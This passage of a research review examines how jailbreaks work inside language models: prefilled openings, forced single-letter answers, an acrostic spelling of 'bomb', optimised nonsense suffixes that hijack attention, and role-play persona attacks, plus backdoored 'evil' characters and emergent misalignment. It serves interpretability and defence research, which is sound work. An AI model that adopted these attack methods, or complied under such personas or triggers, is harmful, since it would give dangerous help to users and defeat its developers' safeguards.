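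Kwon counted refusals by matching phrases. Earlier comparisons of scoring rules showed that this can badly inflate an attack's measured success, but the main result holds here. In a sample of 50 replies under the prefill, 48 contained no refusal phrase, and 45 of those gave harmful content. The rule was less reliable after the harm direction was added, because some replies without a refusal phrase were harmless evasions. The 48 per cent figure may therefore understate how often safe behaviour returned.

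A prefill can also prevent both refusal and harm by changing the subject. When Kwon began the model's reply as if it were introducing a poem, the model almost never refused, but it gave no harmful instructions either. An agreeable opening is enough to prevent a refusal, but whether the model gives a harmful answer also depends on what the opening introduces.

### Continuation heads and safety heads

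In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to trace the model's tendency to continue a text to particular attention heads. They put the same compliant opening either inside the user's turn or just after it, as a prefill. Moving the opening from inside the turn to after it raised the attack's success rate on Llama 2 7B from zero to 16 per cent on one set of requests and from zero to 58 per cent on another. Since the words were the same, their meaning alone can't explain the difference.

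The researchers used patching to find the heads that contributed most to this difference, then switched them off one at a time. They called a head a safety head if the attack succeeded more often without it, and a continuation head if the attack succeeded less often. On the set with a 16 per cent success rate, switching off three safety heads raised the rate to 34 per cent, and switching off three continuation heads lowered it to 11.2 per cent. Switching off three random heads left it at 15.6 per cent.

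Deng and colleagues conclude that the attack succeeds because continuation competes with safety. Their experiment supports the claim that some heads help the attack and others hinder it, but naming the two groups for continuation and safety claims more than that. They defined the groups by their effect on attack success, so a later difference in attack success partly follows from the definition. One could test whether a head serves continuation in general by switching it off while the model continues a harmless story, or by looking for the same head in the base model. Removing the continuation heads also left most of the attack's success intact, so these heads account for at most a small part of it.

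Amplifying the heads had a larger effect. Multiplying the output of three continuation heads by five raised the success rate from 16 to 64 per cent, and doing the same to three safety heads lowered it to 4.4 per cent. But heads amplified this much may do things they never do in an ordinary reply, and Deng and colleagues compared them with random heads only for removal. They also scored just the first 32 tokens by fixed rules, so they could have counted a reply that refused later as a success.

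The safety heads did different jobs in the two models that Deng and colleagues studied. To separate recognising harm from refusing, they asked each model to answer "Yes" if a request was harmful and "No" otherwise. In Llama 2, switching off the safety heads cut correct detection of harmful requests from 89 to 51.5 per cent, which suggests that these heads help to recognise harm. In Qwen2.5 7B, switching them off changed nothing, but amplifying them fivefold cut detection from 97.1 to 44.6 per cent. We would expect this if the heads promote refusal, because the push towards refusing turns "Yes" into "No". Two models can therefore fail under the same prefill even though their internal defences differ.

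### Forcing a single letter

An opening can be forced without any agreeable words. Tests of dangerous knowledge often use multiple-choice questions and tell the model to answer with only a letter. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) asked biology, chemistry and cybersecurity questions from one such test both with and without the answer options. Without the options, Llama 3.1 8B refused some questions in most of ten attempts, but it almost never refused the multiple-choice versions. Its multiple-choice accuracy on those questions was about the same as on the ones it never refused.

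The options might have made the questions look like a harmless exam. To check, the researchers kept the options and removed only the instruction to answer with a letter. They estimated refusal from the probability that the reply would begin with "I", which opened 99.5 per cent of the model's refusals and 1.7 per cent of its other replies. This probability was about 0.5 without the instruction and 0.05 with it, whether the instruction was in the system prompt or the user's message. The demand for a letter was therefore the main cause of the drop in refusals.

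This result alone is weak evidence about the refusal mechanism. A model that follows the instruction can't begin with "I", so the measure would fall even if a refusal signal were fully active. The model's activations are more informative. For questions that Llama usually refused, their cosine similarity to the refusal direction was about 0.11 to 0.12 in the open version and 0.035 to 0.038 in the multiple-choice version, close to the 0.03 for harmless text. The refusal signal itself therefore seems to have been weaker in the multiple-choice version.

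Epifantsev and colleagues argue that the heads that select the answer letter compete with refusal. When they switched off the ten heads that contributed most to the letters, the refusal measure rose from about 0.007 to 0.05, still far below its value of near 0.5 without the letter instruction. Switching off random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. In Qwen3 8B, refusal did not return at all. Competition from these heads may contribute to the lost refusals in Llama, but it does not explain most of them.

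Refusal can also affect a model's answer when it is forced to reply with a single letter. In *Circuits Updates*, a collection of preliminary results from Anthropic, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 questions with two possible answers, and it answered all of them correctly. When they stated before the question that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent, about what guessing would give.

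A feature for the correct answer was still more active on the right option than on the wrong one in about 93 per cent of cases, so Claude generally still had the information. Goel and colleagues traced the errors to a feature that is usually active when Claude refuses a request and offers an alternative. This feature interfered with the heads that pick out the correct option, and suppressing it restored accuracy to 93 per cent. The base model got every question right even with the harmful sentence, which suggests that post-training caused the errors.

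Forcing the model to answer with a letter therefore prevents the usual words of refusal but doesn't necessarily disable the mechanism behind them. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they differ in the model used and in whether the user states a harmful purpose. They show that counting refusals by the first word could miss a model that withholds the answer by choosing the wrong letter.

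### A word assembled letter by letter

Behaviour can also suggest that a model understood a request before it actually had. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a nonsense phrase whose initials spelled "bomb", and told it to put the letters together and explain how to make one. Claude wrote the word and a sentence of basic instructions, then refused to go on. It refused immediately when asked directly.

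To find out whether Claude had understood the request before it wrote "BOMB", the researchers built an attribution graph, which traces how interpretable features inside the model contribute to a particular output token. Separate groups of features took the initials from different words, and each promoted part of the output, but nothing combined them into the concept of a bomb before the word appeared in the reply. Claude also occasionally misspelled the last letters, with a probability of about 10 per cent, which fits this piecemeal assembly.

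This explains the first word but not the next few, because by then Claude could read "BOMB" in its own reply. Features for bombs did become active there, but features for a request to *make* a bomb did not. The two features most relevant to harmful requests reached only about 30 and 10 per cent of their level on the direct request. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that Claude had not yet connected the bomb with the instruction to explain how to make something. Claude produced the next words mainly by copying and following grammar, and in doing so stated the request in plain English.

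They tested this by activating a "make a bomb" feature at the word "BOMB". Features for harmful requests then became active, and Claude could refuse immediately. Activating more general bomb features, at a range of strengths, never made refusal the most likely outcome and raised its probability to 6 per cent at most. If representing the subject were enough to trigger a refusal, the general features should have worked too. However, the successful intervention set the "make a bomb" feature to ten times its later activity, so it does not show that a normal level of activity would have been enough.

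After Claude restated the request, its "make a bomb" features were about 80 per cent as active as when it was asked directly, but it still had only about a 5 per cent chance of refusing. As it went further into the sentence, grammar and consistency increasingly kept it continuing the list it had begun, and it refused when it started a new sentence. Lindsey and colleagues predicted that a reply without punctuation would delay the refusal, and asking for one made the jailbreak somewhat more effective.

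They had less success finding the mechanism behind the new sentence. When they switched off features that mark a new sentence but held the attention patterns fixed, Claude still refused, but without the word "However". When they also let the attention patterns change, Claude kept complying. The features therefore seem to influence refusal by changing attention, which the attribution graph does not explain.

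Claude's late refusal is direct evidence that safety training can act beyond the first words. A scorer that read only 18 tokens, as in some of Kwon's experiments, would probably have recorded this reply as compliance. The case also shows why a model may lack a refusal signal at the start and still produce one later, because Claude had not yet put together the request it would refuse.

Chen and Lindsey (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, described a failed version of the attack that complicates this account. They wrote "bomb" with spaces between the letters, expecting a case halfway between the acrostic and the direct request. Claude refused, but the graph contained no features specific to making a bomb. This suggested that "make" hardly mattered, so they replaced it with "detect". Claude refused that harmless request too, although it answered the same question when the acrostic disguised "bomb".

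In the refusal, Claude claimed that the user had asked about creating explosives, when the user had actually asked about bomb detection. Chen and Lindsey attribute this to the same pressure for a coherent sentence that had kept the acrostic reply going, because once Claude had begun a refusal, the sentence had to name something bad to refuse. When they suppressed the features for refusing, Claude continued with "bomb detection" instead. They suspect that Claude refused because the spaced letters resembled jailbreaks it had learnt to refuse in training, but they found no feature that would confirm this, and much of the refusal in their graph came from activity that their features did not capture.

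## How do optimised nonsense suffixes work?

Many chat services don't let an attacker prefill a reply by writing in the model's turn. The attacker can instead find a prompt that leads the model to write a compliant opening itself. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used an automated search for strings that made such an opening likely when added after a harmful request. Most of these optimised suffixes look like nonsense to people. One suffix, optimised on 25 requests, also worked on 84 of 100 new requests on Llama 2 7B, and some suffixes worked on models not used in the search.

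A suffix leaves the request readable and offers no story or argument for complying. It could work in at least three ways:

- **Forced opening.** The suffix only makes the model begin with a compliant phrase, and the rest follows as it would after a prefill.
- **Crowded-out request.** The suffix stops information about the request from reaching the template tokens, where refusal forms.
- **Compliance feature.** The suffix activates features that themselves stand for complying, whatever the request is.

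Like a prefill, a suffix comes after the request and can't change the activations there, so the explanations differ only about what happens afterwards.

| Explanation | Information from the request at the template tokens | Refusal signal before the reply | Effect of the suffix if someone else supplies the opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced opening | Normal | May stay strong but lose to words of agreement | None |
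| Crowded-out request | Much reduced | Weak, because its input is missing | The suffix still helps |
| Compliance feature | May be normal | Weakened or outweighed by a signal from the suffix | The suffix still helps |

### Attention moves from the request to the suffix

Arditi and colleagues examined one optimised suffix on Qwen 1.8B. They took 128 harmful requests that the model refused and ran each one without a suffix, with the optimised suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. At the last token before the reply, the activations stayed closely aligned with the refusal direction when the suffix was random, but the optimised suffix reduced that alignment to about the level of harmless requests.

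This fall does little to distinguish between the three explanations, because activations at that token partly reflect the reply the model is about to give. The behaviour of the attention heads is more informative. Arditi and colleagues picked the eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction on harmful requests. These heads normally attend to the request, but when the optimised suffix was added, they attended to it instead, and their contribution to the refusal direction dropped sharply.

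We would expect this if the suffix crowds out the request. However, a head's attention weights always sum to 1, so any attention the suffix gains must come from other text. The heads' contribution to refusal could have fallen because they received less from the request, or because what they received from the suffix pointed away from refusal. Splitting each head's output into the part from the request and the part from the suffix would help distinguish these explanations. The evidence is also limited to one suffix on one small model.

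### Where the suffix acts

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied 1,200 suffixes on Gemma 2 2B. Each suffix had been optimised for one request, and they tried the suffixes on 741 requests. They call the share of requests on which a suffix works its universality. Most suffixes worked on more than 2 per cent of requests, and the strongest worked on 20 to 60 per cent.

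To find where the suffixes act, researchers took 1,000 successful attacks and stopped different groups of later tokens from attending to the suffix. Almost every attack failed when they blocked the template tokens, but attacks failed only occasionally when they blocked other groups, such as the opening words of the reply.

The researchers repeated the test with a compliant opening already in place, because blocking the template tokens might have worked only by preventing that opening. For most suffixes, the block still stopped more than 60 per cent of the attacks. Many suffixes also made the prefilled opening more effective than a row of exclamation marks did. Neither result should occur if suffixes work only by producing a compliant opening, since the opening was already supplied.

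A further test paired each failed attack with a successful one on the same request, and copied the attention output at the template tokens from the success into the failure. Most of the 300 failed attacks then succeeded. Extending the copying into the reply helped only slightly, and most of that gain came within the reply's first few tokens.

Ben-Tov and colleagues then measured how much each part of the prompt contributed to the attention output at the last template token. In a given layer, the share of a group of tokens is

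share = (contribution of the group · total output) / (length of the total output)²

All the tokens' shares sum to 1. Optimised suffixes had more than 1.5 times the share of other suffixes, which included random words, irrelevant facts and handwritten demands for agreement. The request's share fell almost to zero. The researchers call this hijacking.

The request's share can be small even when its contribution is unchanged. Suppose the request contributes a vector of length 1, with or without the suffix, and the suffix contributes a perpendicular vector of length 3. The request's share is then 1/(1 + 9), or 10 per cent. A small share therefore doesn't show whether the suffix blocked the request or only added something much larger.

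Suffixes that hijacked more strongly tended to work on more requests. The rank correlation was 0.55 across 350 suffixes in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, and 0.62 across 100 suffixes in layer 21 of Qwen2.5 1.5B. The trend held when the researchers measured hijacking only on prompts that the model refused, so hijacking is not just a sign that the model is about to comply. But a correlation of 0.55 leaves most of the variation between suffixes unexplained.

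### What happens when researchers suppress hijacking

If hijacking makes the attacks work, weakening it should make them fail. Ben-Tov and colleagues found the strongest 1 per cent of attention links from the user's text to the template tokens and cut them to a tenth of their strength. They did this without using information about which part of the prompt was the suffix. The table shows how often 1,500 attack prompts succeeded. The researchers chose the prompts so that 60 per cent succeeded on each model before the links were weakened.

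| Model | Before suppression | After suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 60.0% | 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0% | 16.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 23.7% |

Scores on a general knowledge test fell by no more than about one percentage point, so the models still worked. But the search tunes a suffix closely to one network, and many small changes to that network might stop the suffix from working. A useful control would weaken other links that carry as much total attention.

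### Two explanations at different levels

The forced-opening and crowded-out-request explanations can both be true, because crowding out the request may be how a suffix forces the opening. The search selects suffixes for their effect on the opening, and one way to change the first word of the reply is to weaken the request's influence at the last template token.

The two explanations conflict only if a suffix does nothing more than make the model open with agreement. Supplying that opening and then blocking the suffix separates the two explanations, and the result shows that most of these suffixes do more. The reverse test would be to leave the suffix in place and restore the request's usual contribution to the template tokens. If the model still opened with agreement, the suffix would have to be producing that opening in some other way.

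It is harder to tell whether the suffix crowds out the request or activates a compliance feature, because most of the interventions so far change both effects at once. Suppose a head gives 0.8 of its attention to the suffix, 0.1 to the request and 0.1 to everything else. If the suffix is blocked, the remaining weights are rescaled to sum to 1, so the request's share rises from 0.1 to 0.5. Blocking therefore removes whatever the suffix contributed and also increases attention to the request. Patching has the reverse problem, because the output copied from a run with the suffix contains more information from the suffix and less from the request.

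Suppression is slightly more informative because it weakens the strongest links without giving their weight to others. In the example, the request would stay at 0.1 in that layer. The attacks still mostly failed, which suggests that what the suffix adds matters as well as what it displaces. This isn't conclusive, because the network rescales its activations between steps and later layers can attend to the request again. A cleaner test would remove the suffix's contribution while keeping the request's contribution at its reduced level in every layer.

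### Suffixes that carry a style

Some suffixes carry recognisable features, though these don't necessarily include compliance. In *Unleashing the Unseen*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) built suffixes from harmless examples only. One suffix led models to answer point by point, and another led them to answer in verse. On Llama 2 7B, each produced its style on about 87 per cent of harmless prompts. When the researchers added them to harmful requests, the point-by-point suffix got harmful answers 67.8 per cent of the time and the verse suffix never did.

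The verse suffix is a good control because both suffixes came from examples in which the model answered helpfully, and both strongly affected the style of the reply. Neither fact is therefore enough to explain the lost refusals. Perhaps models write numbered lists of steps almost only when they are complying. But Mistral 7B, which has weaker safety training, gave harmful answers to 66.8 per cent of requests with the verse suffix, so the effect of a style also depends on how firmly the model refuses.

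The researchers also found that, when added to harmless prompts, some suffixes optimised on harmful examples produced replies in a consistent style, such as that of a basic programming exercise. Many others had no effect that the researchers could recognise. A consistent style alone is not evidence of a different speaker, although under a persona theory each style could belong to a different one.

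*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* tested how harm features and suffixes jointly affect refusal. Overriding the harm features suppressed the refusal features further, but this effect was smaller when the suffix itself suppressed refusal more. That fits the idea that a strong suffix cuts the link from harm to refusal, but it could also happen because little refusal activity was left to suppress.

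### Does transfer show that models share representations?

Zou and colleagues searched for suffixes using four open models (two versions of Vicuna and two of Guanaco), then tested them on commercial models whose internals they could not see. The table shows how many of 388 harmful requests succeeded.

| Model attacked | Request alone | One suffix from the four open models | At least one of four suffixes |
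|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

A suffix that exploited only quirks of the model it was optimised on should work no better than random text on other models. When a suffix does transfer, that is good evidence that the models have something relevant in common. It is much weaker evidence that language models in general arrive at the same internal representations, because these models might be alike for more specific reasons.

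One rival explanation is distillation, the training of one model on another's replies. Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, and Zou and colleagues suggested that this might explain the suffixes' high success rate on GPT-3.5. Distillation may itself produce shared representations, so this explanation conflicts only with the broader claim that models converge independently. Overlapping training data could have the same effect. Zou and colleagues proposed distilling other commercial models and checking whether attacks on them became more successful.

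The choice of which strings to report can also exaggerate transfer. The last column counts a request as broken if any of four suffixes worked, which gives the attack more attempts per request than in the column before it. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) instead averaged results over three suffixes from each search and tested 13 open models. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. Transfer between open models was inconsistent, and suffixes optimised for Llama 2 7B did not reliably work even on Llama 2 13B.

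The failure of suffixes to transfer from the smaller Llama model to the 13B model is poor evidence that the two have different representations. Even suffixes optimised on the 13B model raised its rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average. If attacks designed for a model barely work on it, attacks designed for a smaller relative will probably fail too, however similar the two networks are. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) reports a similar case. A suffix optimised for Gemma 2 2B worked on 10 of the 22 requests used to find it, but on none of them when applied to Gemma 2 9B.

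### Tests of the shared-representation account

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, generated 10,000 suffixes for each of four open models. Within a model, the best general predictor of whether a suffix would work on a new request was how far it pushed activations away from the refusal direction. With this push as the only predictor, each increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 4 to 35, depending on the model. Similarity in meaning between the original and new requests explained less than 5 per cent of the variation in success. However, the researchers measured the push just before the reply, so it may only be a sign that the model is about to comply.

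Suffixes optimised on Llama 3.2 1B worked better on Qwen2.5 3B than suffixes optimised on Qwen did on Llama. Similarity between the models can't explain this difference on its own, because it is the same in both directions. Llama was harder to attack, so a suffix strong enough to work on it may have been more than strong enough for Qwen.

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) directly measured how similar 20 open models were to one another. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they found the 100 other prompts with the closest activations in each model, then calculated how much the models' lists overlapped. They used 33 kinds of jailbreak, most of them not suffixes, and measured how well an attack's strength on one model predicted its success on another. Very similar models never had weak transfer by this measure, but some dissimilar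 models had strong transfer.

They then used open models to run a version of the test that Zou and colleagues had proposed. They trained a student model on a teacher's replies to 52,000 harmless instructions, along with refusals that the student had generated. In one student-teacher pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Attacks that were strong on the student now transferred better to the teacher, and so did suffixes optimised on the student. The same happened in the other two pairs.

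This is the best evidence that making models more alike increases transfer, because the researchers deliberately changed how similar the models were. It also shows that a model can acquire another's weaknesses without being trained on the other model's responses to harmful requests. But imitation changes more than the measured similarity. For example, the student may also learn the teacher's usual opening phrases, so a suffix that elicits one from the student would be more likely to elicit one from the teacher. Training the student on a third model's replies would show how much of the increase in transfer depends on imitating the model under attack.

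*AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) found that the relationship between model similarity and suffix transfer depended on whether the models came from the same family. Within a family, similarity and transfer success had a rank correlation of 0.91. Between families, the correlation was −0.34, so more similar models had slightly less transfer. These results may disagree with those of Angell and colleagues because the two studies measured transfer differently. Strong safety training lowers the success rate, which *AnchorRep* used, but it need not change which attacks work best, which Angell and colleagues measured.

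Wertheizer and colleagues also tried to reduce transfer by training a model so that its activations on harmful requests no longer resembled another model's. On Mistral 7B, the success rate of suffixes from other models fell from 36 to 1.1 per cent. However, the training also moved those activations towards the refusal direction, which could have reduced the attacks' success by itself. Training only to make the activations differ, without the other training goals, also stopped nearly all the attacks, but at the strength they used it garbled ordinary replies.

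The success rate of attacks designed for the altered models also fell in 21 of 25 combinations of attack and model, and rose in none. These attacks don't depend on any other model, so they should have worked as well as before if the training had only removed what the models shared. The training therefore seems to have made the models harder to attack in general, so the fall in transfer is weak evidence that shared representations had caused the transfer.

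## Do role-play attacks show that the model contains personas?

A role-play attack assigns the model a character, which an optimised suffix does not do. The attacker might cast the model as a hacker or an intelligence officer and put the harmful request in a scene where that character would have reason to answer. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tested 1,100 combinations of a persona prompt and a harmful question on three open chat models. Depending on the model, 65.3 to 88.5 per cent of the replies were harmful, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 per cent when the model received the question alone.

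Role-play attacks, which get a model to comply by telling it to be someone else, could be taken as evidence for two claims about personas. The weaker claim is that the model represents the traits of various characters and can write as them. Harmless requests already support this, such as asking a model to explain photosynthesis in the voice of a pirate. The stronger claim is that a change of persona caused the compliance. A successful attack doesn't establish this, because there are at least two other possible explanations.

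One rival explanation is that role-play weakens the link between harm and refusal without changing who the model is writing as. Another is that these attacks work mostly because of the task instructions around the harmful request, rather than the character. Role-play prompts often ask for numbered steps, prescribe a format and forbid warnings, and Wei and colleagues had already found that forbidding common refusal phrases could jailbreak GPT-4 without any character.

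All three explanations predict a harmful answer, but if the persona is the cause, the network's representation of the speaker should change, reversing that change should restore safe behaviour, and a cruel character should be more dangerous than a kind one. If the task instructions are the cause, deleting the character from the prompt should leave most of the attack's success rate intact.

### The persona selection model

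Marks and colleagues extended the persona explanation to chat models in general. In their persona selection model, the network has learnt to write many characters, much as an author does, and users mostly interact with one of them, the Assistant. On this account, training on a reply to a prompt makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply, so one can predict the effect of the training by asking what sort of character that is.

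This explains some otherwise strange results. Researchers who trained GPT-4o to write insecure code found that it also began to express a wish to harm people (emergent misalignment). The two behaviours have little in common as tasks, but someone who secretly plants security holes is more likely to be malicious. The model did not become broadly misaligned when the user prompts in its training data asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues compare this to a child who plays a bully in a school play and learns to act rather than to bully.

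The school play also shows that we can learn little about personas from a successful role-play attack, even if the persona selection model is right. The prompt might have replaced the Assistant with a character who is willing to do harm, or the Assistant might still be speaking and playing a part because the user asked it to. The persona selection model allows both, so it does not predict that a successful attack must replace the Assistant.

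### Shoggoths, routers and operating systems

Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a chat model's behaviour the Assistant explains, and describe several views of what else the network might contain. The last column of this table applies three of these views to role-play.

| View | What the network contains besides its personas | How a role-play attack could succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Shoggoth (named after an alien creature) | An agent with inscrutable goals, which wears the Assistant as a mask | The agent changes masks for reasons of its own |
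| Router | A simple mechanism, learnt in post-training, that selects the persona | The prompt triggers the selection of a different persona |
| Operating system | Machinery that simulates characters and has no goals, perhaps with a filter on its output | The prompt makes another character more likely, or gets past the filter |

An example from Marks and colleagues illustrates the router view. Suppose a base model can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train it to be well informed but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to write as a version of Alice who lies. It could also learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. The system would then deceive its users even though neither character is lying.

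The filter in the operating-system view matters for jailbreaks because refusal may not belong to a persona. Most features that researchers find in chat models also exist in the base models, which supports the idea that the Assistant is built from characters the base model had already learned. But a small share are new, under 1 per cent in one study that Marks and colleagues cite, and these often relate to behaviours such as refusal. An attack that disabled such a filter could produce a harmful answer without displacing the Assistant.

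Marks and colleagues do not think the available observations give much evidence for one view over another. In one of their experiments, the user promised Claude Sonnet 4.5 a task it tends to prefer if a coin landed heads and a harmful task if it landed tails, but the message ended before giving the result. Claude continued the user's message with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 versions of the test, the base model usually gave the two results about equal probability.

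Post-training had therefore changed what the network wrote even when it was writing as another character. On the shoggoth view, the network itself has acquired the Assistant's preferences. On the operating-system view, the Assistant's traits have spread to other characters. A third reading is that the network has learnt to tell stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would prefer. The result is nonetheless evidence against the extreme position that a chat model still only predicts its original training text.

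Marks and colleagues also warn that the internal evidence may be biased towards their model. Features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features learnt later. If so, researchers would find the inherited features first and overestimate how much of the network they make up.

### What would count against it?

Marks and colleagues acknowledge that optimised suffixes appear to be in tension with their model. They doubt that any network treats a string of broken words and punctuation at the end of a request as evidence that the Assistant is more willing to help with a crime. Instead, they attribute the attacks' success to "bugs" in the underlying network, which still simulates the Assistant but does so badly, as a drunk author might write a character. Once a bug has produced a compliant opening, the network infers that the Assistant is complying and continues the response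 accordingly.

This is plausible for the continuation, which resembles what happens after a prefill. It is incomplete for the suffix, because Ben-Tov and colleagues found that many suffixes still helped the attack when the compliant opening was already in place. More importantly, "bug" here means whatever the persona account does not explain. If attacks that describe a character work by selecting a persona, and all others work through bugs, then no successful attack can count against the account. To test the distinction, someone would have to say in advance which attacks exploit bugs and how each kind of attack should affect the activations.

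Marks and colleagues show most clearly what they would accept as contrary evidence in their example of a story character who says that water boils at 50°C. The writer may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known any better. Both explanations are consistent with the writer trying to portray the character. But if the writer chose the number to send readers a coded message, the text would serve a purpose outside the portrayal, and that would be evidence against the persona selection model.

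Compliance with a harmful request rarely tests whether a model contains personas, since some character could nearly always have written the reply. A narrower claim, that a particular role-play attack worked by replacing the Assistant with another character, is easier to refute. Character traits tend to come together, so a model writing as a ruthless arms dealer should also describe itself differently and give different advice about a quarrel with a neighbour. If the model complies with the harmful request but still answers such questions exactly as the Assistant would, and its internal representation of the speaker has not changed, the narrower claim fails. The broader claim that the model contains personas would survive, because its defenders could still say that the Assistant was playing a part.

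### The Assistant Axis

To look for the speaker inside the network, Lu and colleagues had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B write as 275 characters, from editors and consultants to ghosts and demons. Each character answered 240 questions under five different system prompts. The researchers kept the replies that expressed the role, averaged the activations over the words of the reply, and did the same for the model's ordinary replies. They then calculated

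Assistant Axis = average activation as the default Assistant − average activation across the characters

A model's position on this axis measures how closely its activations resemble those of its default character. The axis is close to the main dimension along which the characters differ. Evaluators, analysts and consultants are near the Assistant's end in some or all of the models, and bards and ghosts are towards the other end.

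Some of this structure comes from pretraining. When Lu and colleagues steered two base models towards the Assistant's end, the models completed "My job is to" more often with supportive and professional roles, such as therapist or consultant, and less often with a religious purpose. This fits the claim that developers built the Assistant from characters the network already represented.

Another test bears on whether a change along the axis explains successful attacks. The model first played one of the 275 characters and answered an unrelated question, then received a harmful question from the jailbreak set. The further the first reply had drifted from the Assistant, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The harmful text could not have produced the axis reading, because the reading came from the earlier reply.

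But the same role prompt was used for both replies, and it could have moved the activations and increased compliance by separate routes. That would produce a correlation even if the movement had no effect on compliance. Distance from the Assistant also accounts for only about 27 per cent of the variation, given the correlation of 0.52. "Angel" and "demon" lie about equally far from the Assistant, yet the demon gave more harmful replies. The persona explanation predicts this difference, since the character's nature matters as well as the fact that it isn't the Assistant. If any departure from the default simply weakened refusal in general, we would not expect the difference.

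Intervention gives better evidence of a causal role. Lu and colleagues used a method they call activation capping, which changes each activation vector *h* to

new *h* = *h* − *v* × min(*h* · *v* − τ, 0)

where *v* is the Assistant Axis and τ is a threshold near the Assistant's typical position. If the component along the axis is below the threshold, the formula raises it to the threshold. Otherwise it changes nothing. Applied to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, capping cut harmful replies to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60 per cent without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. The researchers had searched over layers and thresholds to find settings with a good balance of safety and ability, so the figure may be somewhat flattering.

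The intervention supports the view that position on the axis affects how models respond to these attacks. It also suggests that the axis is partly distinct from the refusal direction. Steering models towards the Assistant raised refusals only slightly, and in most cases the model engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. For instance, when asked how to disrupt businesses that damage the environment, Llama suggested organising a boycott instead of destroying equipment. Adding the refusal direction would probably make it decline.

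However, capping did not prevent about two in five of the harmful replies, and the axis does not measure identity alone. It contrasts the Assistant with a mix of other characters, so it can include anything that distinguishes the Assistant from them, such as its usual caution. In one conversation, a prompt made Qwen act as an information broker who helped with insider trading. With capping, Qwen still played the broker but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. The part of the activations that made the broker harmful was therefore at least partly separable from the part that made Qwen present itself as a broker.

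The uncapped conversation suggests that the attack did not simply replace one character with another. Qwen moved away from the Assistant's end when the user asked about the broker's background, and back towards it when the user asked for ordinary explanations. After enough ordinary requests, it refused to help obtain a fake passport in half of its attempts, although nobody had told it to stop being the broker. The models can also drift without an attack. Conversations about coding kept them near the Assistant, while conversations with emotionally distressed users, or about the model's own awareness, moved them away. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a single line probably does not fully capture the Assistant.

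### A feature for toxic characters

The Assistant Axis measures distance from one character, but other researchers have looked for harmful characters. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found OpenAI's "toxic persona" feature while studying versions of GPT-4o that had become broadly misaligned through training on narrow, bad data. They applied a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to the model before and after this training, and selected 1,000 features whose activity had increased. They then steered the models with each feature to see which could cause misaligned replies in the original model and suppress them in the retrained ones.

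Ten features stood out, and the toxic persona was the strongest. Several of the others concerned sarcasm or bad advice given as satire. The toxic persona feature separated every misaligned model in the main comparison from every aligned one, and steering with it made GPT-4o write like a comically evil character. The researchers had trained the autoencoder on the base model's activations, so the harmful training had not created the feature from nothing.

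The same feature is strongly active on jailbreaks, particularly those that ask the model to adopt a persona. This helps distinguish persona jailbreaks from other kinds, but it does not explain why they succeed. A feature that responds to text about cruel or unscrupulous people should be active on a prompt that describes such a person, whether the model complies or refuses. To test whether the feature helps these jailbreaks succeed, researchers would need to compare persona jailbreaks that worked with ones that failed, then suppress the feature during the successful ones and see whether the model refuses. The steering experiments by Wang and colleagues show that the feature can cause misaligned replies, but they used retrained models and direct steering, without role-play prompts.

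### Two empty cells

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, compared a successful attack with a failed one. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B on answers written in an evil, flattering or fact-inventing character. They then made harmful requests in prompts framed to suit the trained character, and counted an attack as successful only if the reply gave usable help. The attacks succeeded on 45 to 81 per cent of requests to the retrained models and at most 1 per cent of requests to the original models.

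The original models therefore did not comply merely because a prompt appealed to a bad character, so the study is a poor guide to the attacks that Lu and colleagues used, which succeeded on ordinary chat models. But it does show that training can install a character that a prompt later brings out. In another version, the researchers trained a Qwen model on 500 evil answers paired with a trigger word and 500 normal answers without one. The model refused 97 per cent of harmful requests when the trigger was absent, but gave harmful help 95 per cent of the time when given the trigger and a suitable prompt.

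To compare activations inside the model, Su and colleagues used a persona vector, a direction in activation space that corresponds to a character trait. In the evil version of Qwen, activations moved strongly along the "evil" vector during successful persona prompts and stayed near their normal level during failed direct requests. These results don't cover failed persona prompts or successful direct requests.

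| | The model gives harmful help | The model does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Persona prompt** | Strong "evil" reading | Not compared |
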